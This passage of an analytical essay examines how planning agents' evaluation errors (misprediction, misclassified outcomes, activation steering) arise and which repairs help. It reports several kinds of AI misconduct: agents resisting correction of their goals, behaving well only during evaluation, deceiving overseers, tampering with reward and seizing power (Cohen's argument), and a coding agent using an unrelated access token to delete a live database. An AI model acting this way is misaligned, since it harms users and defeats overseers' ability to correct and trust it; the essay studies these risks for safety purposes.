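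Turner also tells a story about a mother whose son misbehaves at school. In one version she gets him to care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard, and in the other he cares about working hard itself. At first the two boys behave alike. As the first boy gets smarter, he notices that his model of his mother gives higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym teacher, because she has a crush on the teacher. Eventually he finds that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard makes the model return ten million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second boy could discover the same thing, but he would have no reason to draw the scribbles, because they wouldn't help him work hard.

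Turner thinks of the second boy's motives as many influences on his decisions, each active in certain situations. A liking for candy might consist of thousands of small rules, such as reaching for visible candy when hungry. Removing one rule would not stop the person from liking candy or create a dangerous loophole. But one badly wrong score can ruin a planner that searches every possible plan for the one with the highest score. Turner similarly expects that a fanatic for pink diamonds and a fanatic for white ones would both keep making diamonds if they became superintelligent.

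Foster pointed out a drawback of this tolerance. If an influence is active only in some situations, the designers can't count on it in a new one.

Turner sketches a program for an agent of the second kind. It starts with a plan to do nothing and samples five changes. It predicts the consequences of a change, accepts the change if they score higher under the agent's diamond value than those of the current plan, and continues until it finds no further improvement. Turner calls the code preliminary and thinks it leaves a lot out. As written, it would go from an idle laboratory to mining, which scores 10, and then to imitation stones, which score 100, if it sampled those changes. It considers far fewer plans than an exhaustive search, but it has no separate step to check whether a rating is trustworthy.

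### The pressure that remains

Critics doubt that acting on a value removes the problem. *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be Adversarially Robust?* asks what inside a well-designed agent would try to defeat its own safety. One participant in the discussion answered that the planning module would. It searches for plans that the value function scores highly, and plans that exploit the function's mistakes score highest.

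Another participant replied that an agent makes specific requests of its planner, such as a route to a bar or a way to get promoted, and can reject an answer that seems too extreme. It needn't ask for the highest possible score, just as a sensible person wouldn't pay someone to write the most convincing plan imaginable. But the participant accepted that an agent is optimizing its value function if it runs a tree search and takes the action with the highest value. The diamond agent works this way, so Turner's argument applies to it only if some other part of the agent decides when to run the search and how far to trust the result.

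The critic compared the value function's mistakes to a thousand needles in a haystack. Good habits of thought might keep the planner away from all but five, the critic argued, but an optimizer is good at finding needles. The defender replied that the agent would be looking for diamonds, not needles, and that any planner in a complicated world has to ignore most possible plans anyway. Both points seem right. The agent has no motive to look for mistakes, but it may still come across one, and its response would then depend on the kind of mistake.

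Human experience only partly supports Turner's view. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, pointed out that people already restrict their thinking in the way Turner describes, yet they often fall for scams, cults and strange ideologies. Turner answered that in most such cases other people had designed the ideas to win converts. Dai replied that many strange religions and philosophies come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner accepted that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed, but maintained that exhaustive planners face a far worse version of the problem. Dai also argued that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as the society does, and would then encounter dangerous ideas about as often.

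Dai and Turner also disagreed about competition. Dai expected that if two AIs started with equal resources, one that came as close as it could to comparing all plans would beat one that didn't. Turner expected the opposite, because the exhaustive planner has to examine deceptive plans and spend effort protecting itself from them. In the example with false scores, the planner that compares a million plans averages 15 diamonds and loses to the one that compares ten thousand. If its scores were all accurate, it would get 39 and win. Searching harder should therefore help an agent compete until false scores become common, which takes more search if the agent predicts better.

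Self-improvement could bring the danger back. Turner imagines Nate Soares of MIRI objecting that getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options. Turner answers that an agent that wants diamonds won't make itself smarter in a way it expects to lead to self-deception. Rohin Shah was less confident. He thought that if people could edit their own brains, several of them would not be cautious enough to avoid destroying themselves. Such people may misjudge an edit even if they want to stay sane.

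### Mispredictions and self-alteration

Turner and the critics mostly discuss evaluation errors as a single group, but the argument leads to a different conclusion for each of misprediction, activation steering and misclassification. The conclusion about activation steering is close to what Turner and others argue directly. The sharp contrast with misclassification is an inference from the definitions.

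A reflective planner has good reason to discount doubtful predictions. If it expects 40 diamonds from an untested synthesis but knows that its forecasts for new processes are usually too high, its own goal gives it a reason to lower the estimate. It can also run a small trial or compare fewer plans. It doesn't need a separate motive to be honest about forecasts, because a false forecast leaves it with fewer diamonds by its own count.

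A planner that has a reason to be careful may still not be good at it. A forum user called tailcalled imagined the boy who values hard work reading some popular neuroscience and deciding that brain surgery would make him less distractible. The boy asks a friend to operate, and dies. Turner agreed that the boy could make this mistake, and claimed only that he wouldn't go looking for it. Turner also expects a very wide search to find any flaws in the prior expectations behind Smith and Winkler's correction.

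The agent's estimate of its own reliability is also a prediction, so it can be wrong. Suppose the agent believes that one plan in a billion has a false score, when the real figure is one in a million. It would expect about 39 diamonds from comparing a million plans, so it would choose that search over smaller ones, but it would get 15 on average. A world model trained on no examples of a seal bursting may also fail to predict how often a search will select a plan that bursts one.

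The case that a planner would avoid rewriting its own concept is stronger, because if it judges plans by its current concept, a higher score from the rewritten one doesn't count in a plan's favour. Turner accepts that an agent's diamond value can be fooled, but argues that the value won't lead the agent to favour a plan to fool that value. Wanting to preserve its current concept can also make an agent resist correction, as in Everitt and colleagues' gridworld. In Turner's example, a boy who values hard work also thinks about how his values might drift and how to prevent it.

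Reflection is less reliable against drift, as when thinking about a jeweller's window raises the reading for an idle laboratory. If the agent separately predicts that the laboratory will contain no diamonds, it can notice the conflict and ignore the reading. If the reading is its only estimate of the number of diamonds, the agent has nothing to compare it with.

Motivated reasoning may work like this in people. In Turner's example, the part of a person that wants a gold laptop dwells on how the purchase will help the economy, and this wins over the part that cares about other people. Turner expects sufficiently smart agents to settle such conflicts by bargaining between their values. This is a conjecture, and until an agent's values do bargain, one motive can gain by misleading another.

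Some plans might corrupt the agent while it is reading them, so it would have to avoid them before examining them in detail. Turner describes a considerate man who becomes abusive whenever he and his wife stay at a particular holiday home. If he knows this about himself in advance and is somewhere else when he decides, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the behaviour. A planner would likewise need to recognize a dangerous line of thought from its outline.

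### Misclassified outcomes

Suppose that the one plan in a million is a recipe for 1,000 Liemonds, the imaginary stones that the concept wrongly counts as diamonds. The real yields stay the same, so the designers would still want the agent to compare ten thousand plans. But the agent, using its own concept, expects 30 diamonds from comparing a hundred plans, 45 from ten thousand and about 647 from a million.

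The agent therefore chooses the widest of the three searches because it understands its own planning. It may know exactly what the stones contain and how often a search will find the recipe, but this gives it no reason to reject the recipe, because it considers what the designers see as a loophole to be a clever new process. The calculation assumes that the agent scores outcomes only with this concept, and that nothing else in the agent would lead it to reject the recipe.

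Steven Byrnes made a similar criticism of Turner's essays. A programmer and an AI that acts on a value each want diamonds as they understand them. If their understandings differ, the programmer sees the AI exploiting an edge case, while the AI sees an excellent way to make diamonds. Byrnes thought that Turner's account leaves this conflict in place and only stops mentioning the programmer. After the two had talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to unclear writing and clarified what "grader-optimizer" meant, but this doesn't remove the difference between the programmer's understanding and the AI's.

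An unnamed colleague raised a related objection, suggesting that from a human's point of view, such an agent would be searching for outcomes that its values overrate compared with what the human wants. Turner replied that this wouldn't be the optimizer's curse, and that it usually isn't true. If a child likes mocha and a parent likes latte, the child isn't searching for ways to differ from the parent. But Turner agreed that if an AI valued paperclips and humans valued love, its plans would be systematically bad for humans.

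The mocha example is right that an agent that makes Liemonds isn't trying to disappoint anyone. The designers still get no diamonds, and the agent won't detect the problem by reflecting, because Turner's argument concerns errors relative to the agent's own values. The result is therefore also limited as evidence against Turner, who never claimed that reflection would correct a wrong value.

An agent with no reason to reject Liemonds may still have no reason to look for them. In the Liemond debate, Turner's side expected each success with real diamonds to strengthen the methods behind it, so the agent would consider plans for real diamonds more often. The other side answered that an agent needs a reliable measure of success before it can repeat what worked. If the agent ever makes a batch of Liemonds, its concept will score them as the best result so far, and the same learning process will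 strengthen whatever led to them.

### When something else conflicts with the concept

A reflective agent can reject a misclassified outcome if it has another standard to check the concept against. In one proposal, by Vivek Hebbar, the agent is loyal to an idealized goal and treats its current way of judging plans as an attempt to approximate that goal. It can then believe that some plans would score highly by its current judgement but do badly by the ideal one. It avoids searching for the highest-scoring plan, and it willingly replaces its judgement with a better approximation.

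An agent like Hebbar's could treat its concept of diamond as a possibly mistaken estimate of what the designers meant. A chemist's report would then be a reason to change the score. However, someone still has to make the agent aim at what the designers meant and give it a way to learn what that is. A commenter on Hebbar's proposal said they didn't know what their own idealized goal was, and asked what it would mean to approximate it.

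Turner rejected the idea as a description of people. On his account, no hidden ideal goal lies behind the many small influences on a person's decisions. This makes his theory simpler, but it also removes the standard the agent could use to find its own concept mistaken. Conflicts between the influences could partly replace that standard. If one part of the agent responds to sparkle and another to chemical structure, a suspicious stone may satisfy only one of them.

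Shah gave the example of an AI that runs fleets of diamond factories and finds a process that uses less energy but adds impurities. The AI isn't sure how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Saving even 0.001% would be enormous at that scale, so it studies its own concept before deciding. Shah thought this looked very much like an agent defending its concept against its own plans, which Turner had described as a problem for grader-optimizers. But the AI investigates because it is uncertain. If it had been fully confident that the impure stones counted as diamonds, it would have switched processes without investigating.

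Another goal can also outweigh the concept. Suppose the agent could make 24 diamonds or 1,440 Liemonds in a day, and it cares about not deceiving its designers. If it subtracts 500 points for deception, it still makes the Liemonds, because 940 is more than 24, but if it subtracts 1,500, it makes the diamonds. For this to work, its world model has to predict that the designers would feel deceived, and the second goal has to be strong enough to outweigh what the agent would gain by making Liemonds at that scale.

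Agents might also revise their goals by studying themselves. A commenter on Turner's essay imagined the boy who values hard work moving to a tropical island, where he takes his lessons online and his grandmother bakes him cakes and never disciplines him. His habits no longer help because they depend on a classroom. But he can notice what they were for, adopt hard work as an explicit goal, and plan around the new distractions. The commenter expected advanced AIs to do this with all their values and combine the results into a single goal to maximize.

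This would help if the diamond agent concluded that its habits were for getting real diamonds. But if training never included a Liemond, the agent's history fits "diamonds" and "diamonds or Liemonds" equally well. The commenter worried about a worse mistake, that an AI might decide its concern for humans really served some more abstract purpose that didn't require any humans. Someone replied that an agent's existing values would guide any such revision, and doubted that many children who begin with values like not killing abandon them when they become reflective adults.

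### Putting the right value in place

If reflection protects whatever value an agent already has, the designers have to get that value right first. Foster thought this would be easier than building a good grader-optimizer, which needs both a grader that never overrates a plan and training that makes the agent pursue the grader's verdict. An agent that acts on a value, such as diamonds, needs only the training that makes it pursue them.

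Shah objected that the training itself depends on accurate judgement. If the agent puts a picture of diamonds in front of a camera and the designers reward it because they think the stones are real, they strengthen a motive to make pictures. Similarly, the mother might end up with a son who values challenging work, signs up for harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Shah concluded that both designs face the same underlying problem of judging what the AI is doing and why.

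Foster came to agree that neither design was obviously better, though he still leaned towards acting on values. He argued that if the designers could read the agent's reasons for its plans, they could shape its motives during training instead of having to guard a grader the whole time the agent was running. Shah leaned the other way, if he had to choose, because people don't yet know exactly what they want an AI to value and might prefer one that follows a process they trust.

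### Tests of the argument

The debate rests mainly on thought experiments and introspection. More recent experiments support part of the second premise. For example, a planner that could foresee the results of Liu and colleagues' maze experiment would have a reason to choose among a generator's proposals instead of running a gradient search. But the researchers compared the methods and changed the planner themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a planner would make that choice on its own.

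The experiments by He and colleagues with confidence as a reward also don't test Turner's argument, which concerns an agent that controls its own search. The language model in these experiments could not turn down the reward or choose another way to learn.

In a direct test, researchers would tell a capable model how often each search method returns plans with false scores, then let it choose a method. In one version, the false scores would come from bad predictions. In the other, the predictions would be right, but the model's learned concept would overrate certain outcomes. If the analysis here is correct, a model that pursues its goal competently will avoid the wide search in the first version and choose it in the second. The researchers would have to instil the flawed concept through training, without describing it as flawed in the instructions. If they did describe it that way, a model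 that optimizes for their approval could reject the overrated outcomes for that reason alone.

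## Which error is most dangerous, and how repairing one affects the others

Designers with limited time have to decide which of the three errors to work on first. The harm depends more on what the agent does next, and on whether anyone finds out in time to stop it, than on the size of the error in the score. A score that is 1,000 diamonds too high can lead only to an idle laboratory, while a small overestimate can lead the agent to try something that wrecks the press.

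| | Misprediction | Misclassification | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent stay effective in the outside world? | Less so, because its plans fail | Yes | It may go idle, or it may act to protect its reading |
| Does anything show the agent that it has failed? | Usually the result does | Not by its own concept | No, because the reading is high |
| What does greater capability do? | Shrinks the error but can raise the stakes | Makes the wrong outcome easier to achieve | Makes tampering easier to plan |
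| Can people notice in time? | Often, unless one act is enough | Only if they inspect the results themselves | Easily if the agent goes idle, hardly at all if it hides its plans |

Misclassification is a reasonable default choice for the most dangerous error. On a first reading of the table, it looks like an agent skillfully pursuing the wrong goal, while misprediction looks like incompetence and activation steering looks like an agent disabling itself. However, this ranking has serious exceptions.

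### Skill applied to the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. In one, an agent had learned to reach a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got through the levels competently but went to the wrong place. An agent that had lost its skill would have got stuck. The paper suggests that pursuing the wrong goal with skill may be more dangerous than losing the skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

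*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a similar experiment in which agents earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers later supplied more keys than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys long after they had enough.

A more capable evaluator isn't necessarily harder to fool. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attack on the Go program KataGo. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Giving KataGo more search made the attack harder, but the attack still worked at 10 million search steps per move. The result shows that a system can be better than any human on average and still make mistakes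 that an opponent can reliably find. It doesn't isolate misclassification, because KataGo's evaluations mix forecasting with judging.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives two reasons to worry less about goal misgeneralization. Every example it found came from a demonstration rather than a deployed system. It also argues that a wrong goal often shows up as poor performance. For example, a classifier that has learned to call a tumour malignant whenever there is a ruler in the photograph will do badly on more varied photographs, so nobody is likely to deploy it.

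This protects the designers only if their tests include cases where the two goals differ. Photographs without rulers are easy to find, but designers can't test an agent on Liemonds until someone has thought of them. An agent that predicts it will be corrected might also behave well only during tests. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* mentions simulated organisms that evolved to recognize when they were being evaluated, stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation, and resumed it afterwards. Penalizing the misbehaviour that supervisors catch can teach an agent to misbehave in ways they miss.

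### Why mispredictions favour no particular goal

The commenter who listed the possible errors of a diamond-maximizing agent said that flaws in its world model or planning don't necessarily push it towards a wrong goal. That is a reason to rank misprediction low in danger.

Suppose the agent carries out several plans that its world model overrates. In one the press jams, in another the graphite burns, and in another a dealer sends gravel. These results have nothing in common except a lack of diamonds, and once the agent counts its diamonds, it has no reason to repeat any of the plans. But if its concept overrates Liemonds, better planning, more equipment and more money all lead to more Liemonds.

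Mispredictions can still lead an agent to make the same mistake repeatedly. If the world model always overestimates the pressure a seal can take, the plans with the highest predicted yields will tend to use the highest pressures, and the agent will burst one seal after another until it learns better. But it doesn't want burst seals, and would switch to a lower pressure if it knew what would happen. An agent with the wrong concept, by contrast, would knowingly trade a real diamond for two Liemonds.

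The reply in that exchange, that small differences add up under hard training, is a worry about misclassification, because an AI that pursues a flawed predictor of diamonds has a flawed concept. The commenter had assumed a utility function written by hand, which the agent's learning couldn't affect. But if the concept is learned, and the agent trains its scoring network on impossible simulated states, errors in the world model can leave a lasting bias in the concept.

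### One irreversible mistake

A misprediction can cause a catastrophe even when the planner's goal is right. The OECD incident record *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all the backups. The outage lasted 30 hours.

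According to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, the agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. Instead of asking what to do, it looked for a workaround and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS hadn't realized that the token could also reach the live system. The agent later said that it had guessed instead of verifying, and hadn't checked whether the storage volume it deleted was shared between environments. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the events look like a misprediction. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports a similar accident. (A junction is a link that makes one folder's contents appear inside another.)

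More capable agents make such errors in a smaller share of their actions, but people also give them more to do. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a year, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of a disaster that year is about 1%. If its successor is ten times as reliable but takes a hundred times as many actions, the chance rises to about 9.5%.

An agent can learn from a mistake only if it survives it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) studies agents whose choices are guaranteed to become as good as possible in the long run, whatever environment they are in. This guarantee requires an agent to keep testing actions it is unsure about. The paper concludes that if the environment contains traps, such agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. For example, an agent unsure whether it could fly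 by jumping from high enough would eventually jump to find out.

The alternative is an agent that stops exploring when another trial is unlikely to be worthwhile. It is safer, but it may never correct some of its mispredictions.

### Seizing power to protect a reading

The rats that stimulated their own brains harmed only themselves, and an agent that edits its own concept might likewise stop doing anything else. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent could do far more damage. They analyse an idealized agent that learns what its goal is from what it observes. If people send it a large reward when they are satisfied with something about the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

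In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a program passes it to the agent as a reward. From what the agent has seen so far, its reward could be either the number on the box or the number the camera reads. The agent can find out which by putting a paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent now does best by controlling what the camera reads.

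Cohen gives six assumptions under which this leads to disaster:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't begin with a strong bias towards the explanation that its reward is the number on the box.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. It has enough freedom of action that some way of taking over the world exists.
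6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible.

After editing the memory cell that holds its reward, the agent would still need enough power to stop people from shutting down the computer, which they would do if they caught it tampering. The agent also has no natural stopping point. Suppose it counts a million future steps, each worth at most 1. Raising its chance of full reward at each step from 0.999999 to 0.9999999 adds 0.9 to its expected total. If its goal gives no weight to the energy it uses, it will keep adding protection, even against comets. The University of Oxford's summary of the research, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, describes the result as competition for resources such as energy, which would leave people with none for growing food.

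An agent like this might also give no warning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the mere prospect of tampering gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and deceive people. Until it had a workable plan for taking over, it might do its assigned task well only to avoid suspicion. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) pointed out that if people supply the reward, an agent could also have an incentive to coerce or harm them.

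The main objection is that trained agents may not pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers, for example, reward without pizza to pizza without reward. He argues against assuming that training produces such agents. Cohen replies that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games can succeed only by treating some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. The agent can interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it a reward. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without a learned model of the world. The objection is therefore weaker against a system programmed to search for high predicted reward.

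It is still strong against a planner that judges the future with its current concept. Such a planner has no reason to delude itself, as *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* also argues. The danger returns if the planner's concept responds to sensor readings, or if the planner learns what "diamond" means from signals it can control.

Cohen accepts other exceptions. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is so much simpler than a theory about computers on planet Earth that the program would never test the alternative. An agent that optimizes only its next few rewards would expect to lose more reward by experimenting than it would gain. Cohen also doubts that an agent too weak to take over would tamper openly, because people would shut it down.

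The last two assumptions are harder to judge. The interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and asked whether other advanced AIs might stop the agent. Cohen answered that the other AIs would stand aside if the agent offered them maximum reward. This seems right if they seek reward, but an AI that cared about diamonds or people would have a reason to refuse.

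None of this applies to drift, where a stray thought raises a plan's score during planning. Drift can make the agent choose badly, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to defend a high reading after it has chosen. So activation steering includes the mildest failures in the comparison and possibly the worst.

### How one repair changes the others

A better world model can reduce the number of real diamonds. Suppose an agent's concept overrates Liemonds, but its world model wrongly predicts that a Liemond recipe will produce nothing, so the agent mines 10 diamonds instead. Engineers then improve the world model until it correctly predicts 200 Liemonds. The agent switches from mining to the recipe, because the wrong forecast no longer masks the fault in its concept. Under the definitions used here, that forecast wasn't a misprediction, since a chemist would count no diamonds in either the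 predicted or the actual outcome. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* makes the general point that better predictions can make outcomes worse if the part of the agent that scores plans is biased.

Better prediction also makes tampering easier. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. An agent with a crude model of the game would be unlikely to find the bug, but one that understood the software could use it to set its own score. They expect tampering to become more common as agents get better at planning and prediction.

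When a better world model makes new outcomes reachable, the designers should test the concept on those outcomes before they let the agent pursue them. Keeping the model poor to avoid these outcomes would be a mistake, because an agent with a poor model causes accidents and can't recognize a delusion.

Current-concept evaluation removes the planner's reason to rewrite its concept, but it can leave the planner with a reason to stop the designers from doing so. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) found this incentive in simulations of an agent that built petrol cars until someone pressed a button. The agent had no incentive to avoid an edit that raised its reward for electric cars but left petrol cars more rewarding, since the edit wouldn't change what it built. It avoided an edit that made the two equally rewarding, since it might then build electric cars. It also had an incentive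 to block any physical process that would corrupt its reward function.

The incentive that protects a good concept from damage also protects a bad one from repair. An agent can avoid a correction without fighting its designers. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* compares this to people who never try cigarettes because they don't want to start craving them. An agent that makes Liemonds could similarly avoid sending samples to the one laboratory that would reject them. Byrnes thinks the incentive is a very strong default but not inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their own desires. An agent with a second goal, such as honesty towards its designers, might accept a correction even though its diamond concept gives it a reason to refuse.

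Limiting the search reduces both misprediction and misclassification. A planner that compares fewer plans is less likely to come across one with a wildly optimistic forecast or one that produces Liemonds. The designers don't need to know which plans are bad or why.

This repair lowers the yield when the scores are accurate, and the loss can be especially large for tasks that need an original plan. FAR.AI considers imitation one of the safer training methods, but notes that it only reaches around human performance. Making the evaluator harder to fool can also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. In 2022, an image classifier with one of the best provable defences against small changes to its input got 84% of ordinary images right, a level that undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier.

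Limiting the search helps less against activation steering, because a stray thought of a jeweller's window can raise a plan's score even if the planner compares only two plans. If the planner scores plans by its future reading, and there is an obvious way to change that reading, the planner may think of it among its first few ideas.

Updating the concept is the direct remedy for misclassification, but it gives the agent a new way to influence its own goal. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write an update that makes its reward function always return the maximum. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes a subtler case, in which an algorithm asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns a reward when the user enters it correctly. The algorithm therefore has a reason to tell the user the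 password. Making the learning process uninfluenceable prevents this, because the agent then can't manipulate what it learns.

Byrnes describes the choice between updating the agent's desires and leaving them fixed as "pick your poison". If the designers keep updating them, the agent comes to want whatever the feedback rewards, including loopholes and coerced approval. If they stop, the agent has to apply an old concept to a changing world. Byrnes thinks selective updates may help. In his account, people learn compassion mainly when others are physically present, and don't unlearn it in their absence. The designers could likewise update the diamond agent's concept only after a chemist has tested a real stone, not from photographs or the agent's own reports. The agent could still choose which stones to submit, so the chemist would need to take samples at random.

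Another option is to give the checker its own search. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes a reward agent that looks for situations the main system rates highly and a person would rate low. The checker would then try to find Liemonds before the planner does. The proposal requires the checker to be more powerful than the planner in some sense, and any flaw that neither the checker nor the person can detect would remain.

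### Where to spend limited effort

For most agents in use today, the best place to start is limiting what any single action can destroy. PocketOS would have lost much less if the token had worked only in staging, or if the backups had been out of the agent's reach. These measures don't require anyone to know which error will occur. A delay before irreversible actions also gives a chemist time to look at the predicted stones. FAR.AI favours alignment methods that still work when one component fails. In 2023, it put only a 20% chance on anyone solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms society. But a sufficiently capable agent that wanted power could look for ways around the limits on its actions.

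If a planner scores the future with a fixed concept, its designers' next priority should be correcting that concept. Ordinary experience and the developers' wish to sell a working product will both improve the planner's world model, but neither reliably corrects a concept that overrates fakes nobody checks. Before the planner is capable enough to stop them, the designers should also make sure they can change the concept without its cooperation.

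The order of repairs is different for a planner that seeks a high future reading. Even a perfect concept of diamond won't help, because the planner can get a higher score by replacing the concept. The designers have to change the scoring rule first. If the agent learns its goal from people's verdicts, the designers have to protect those verdicts before collecting more of them.

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead has little to gain from a long campaign to seize power. Its designers can concentrate on bad forecasts and on fakes it could make quickly, though they give up using it for projects that take years.

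The advice is hardest to apply to a single network with no separate world model or concept. Retraining it to improve its forecasts may also change what it pursues, so its designers would have to test again for wrong goals each time.
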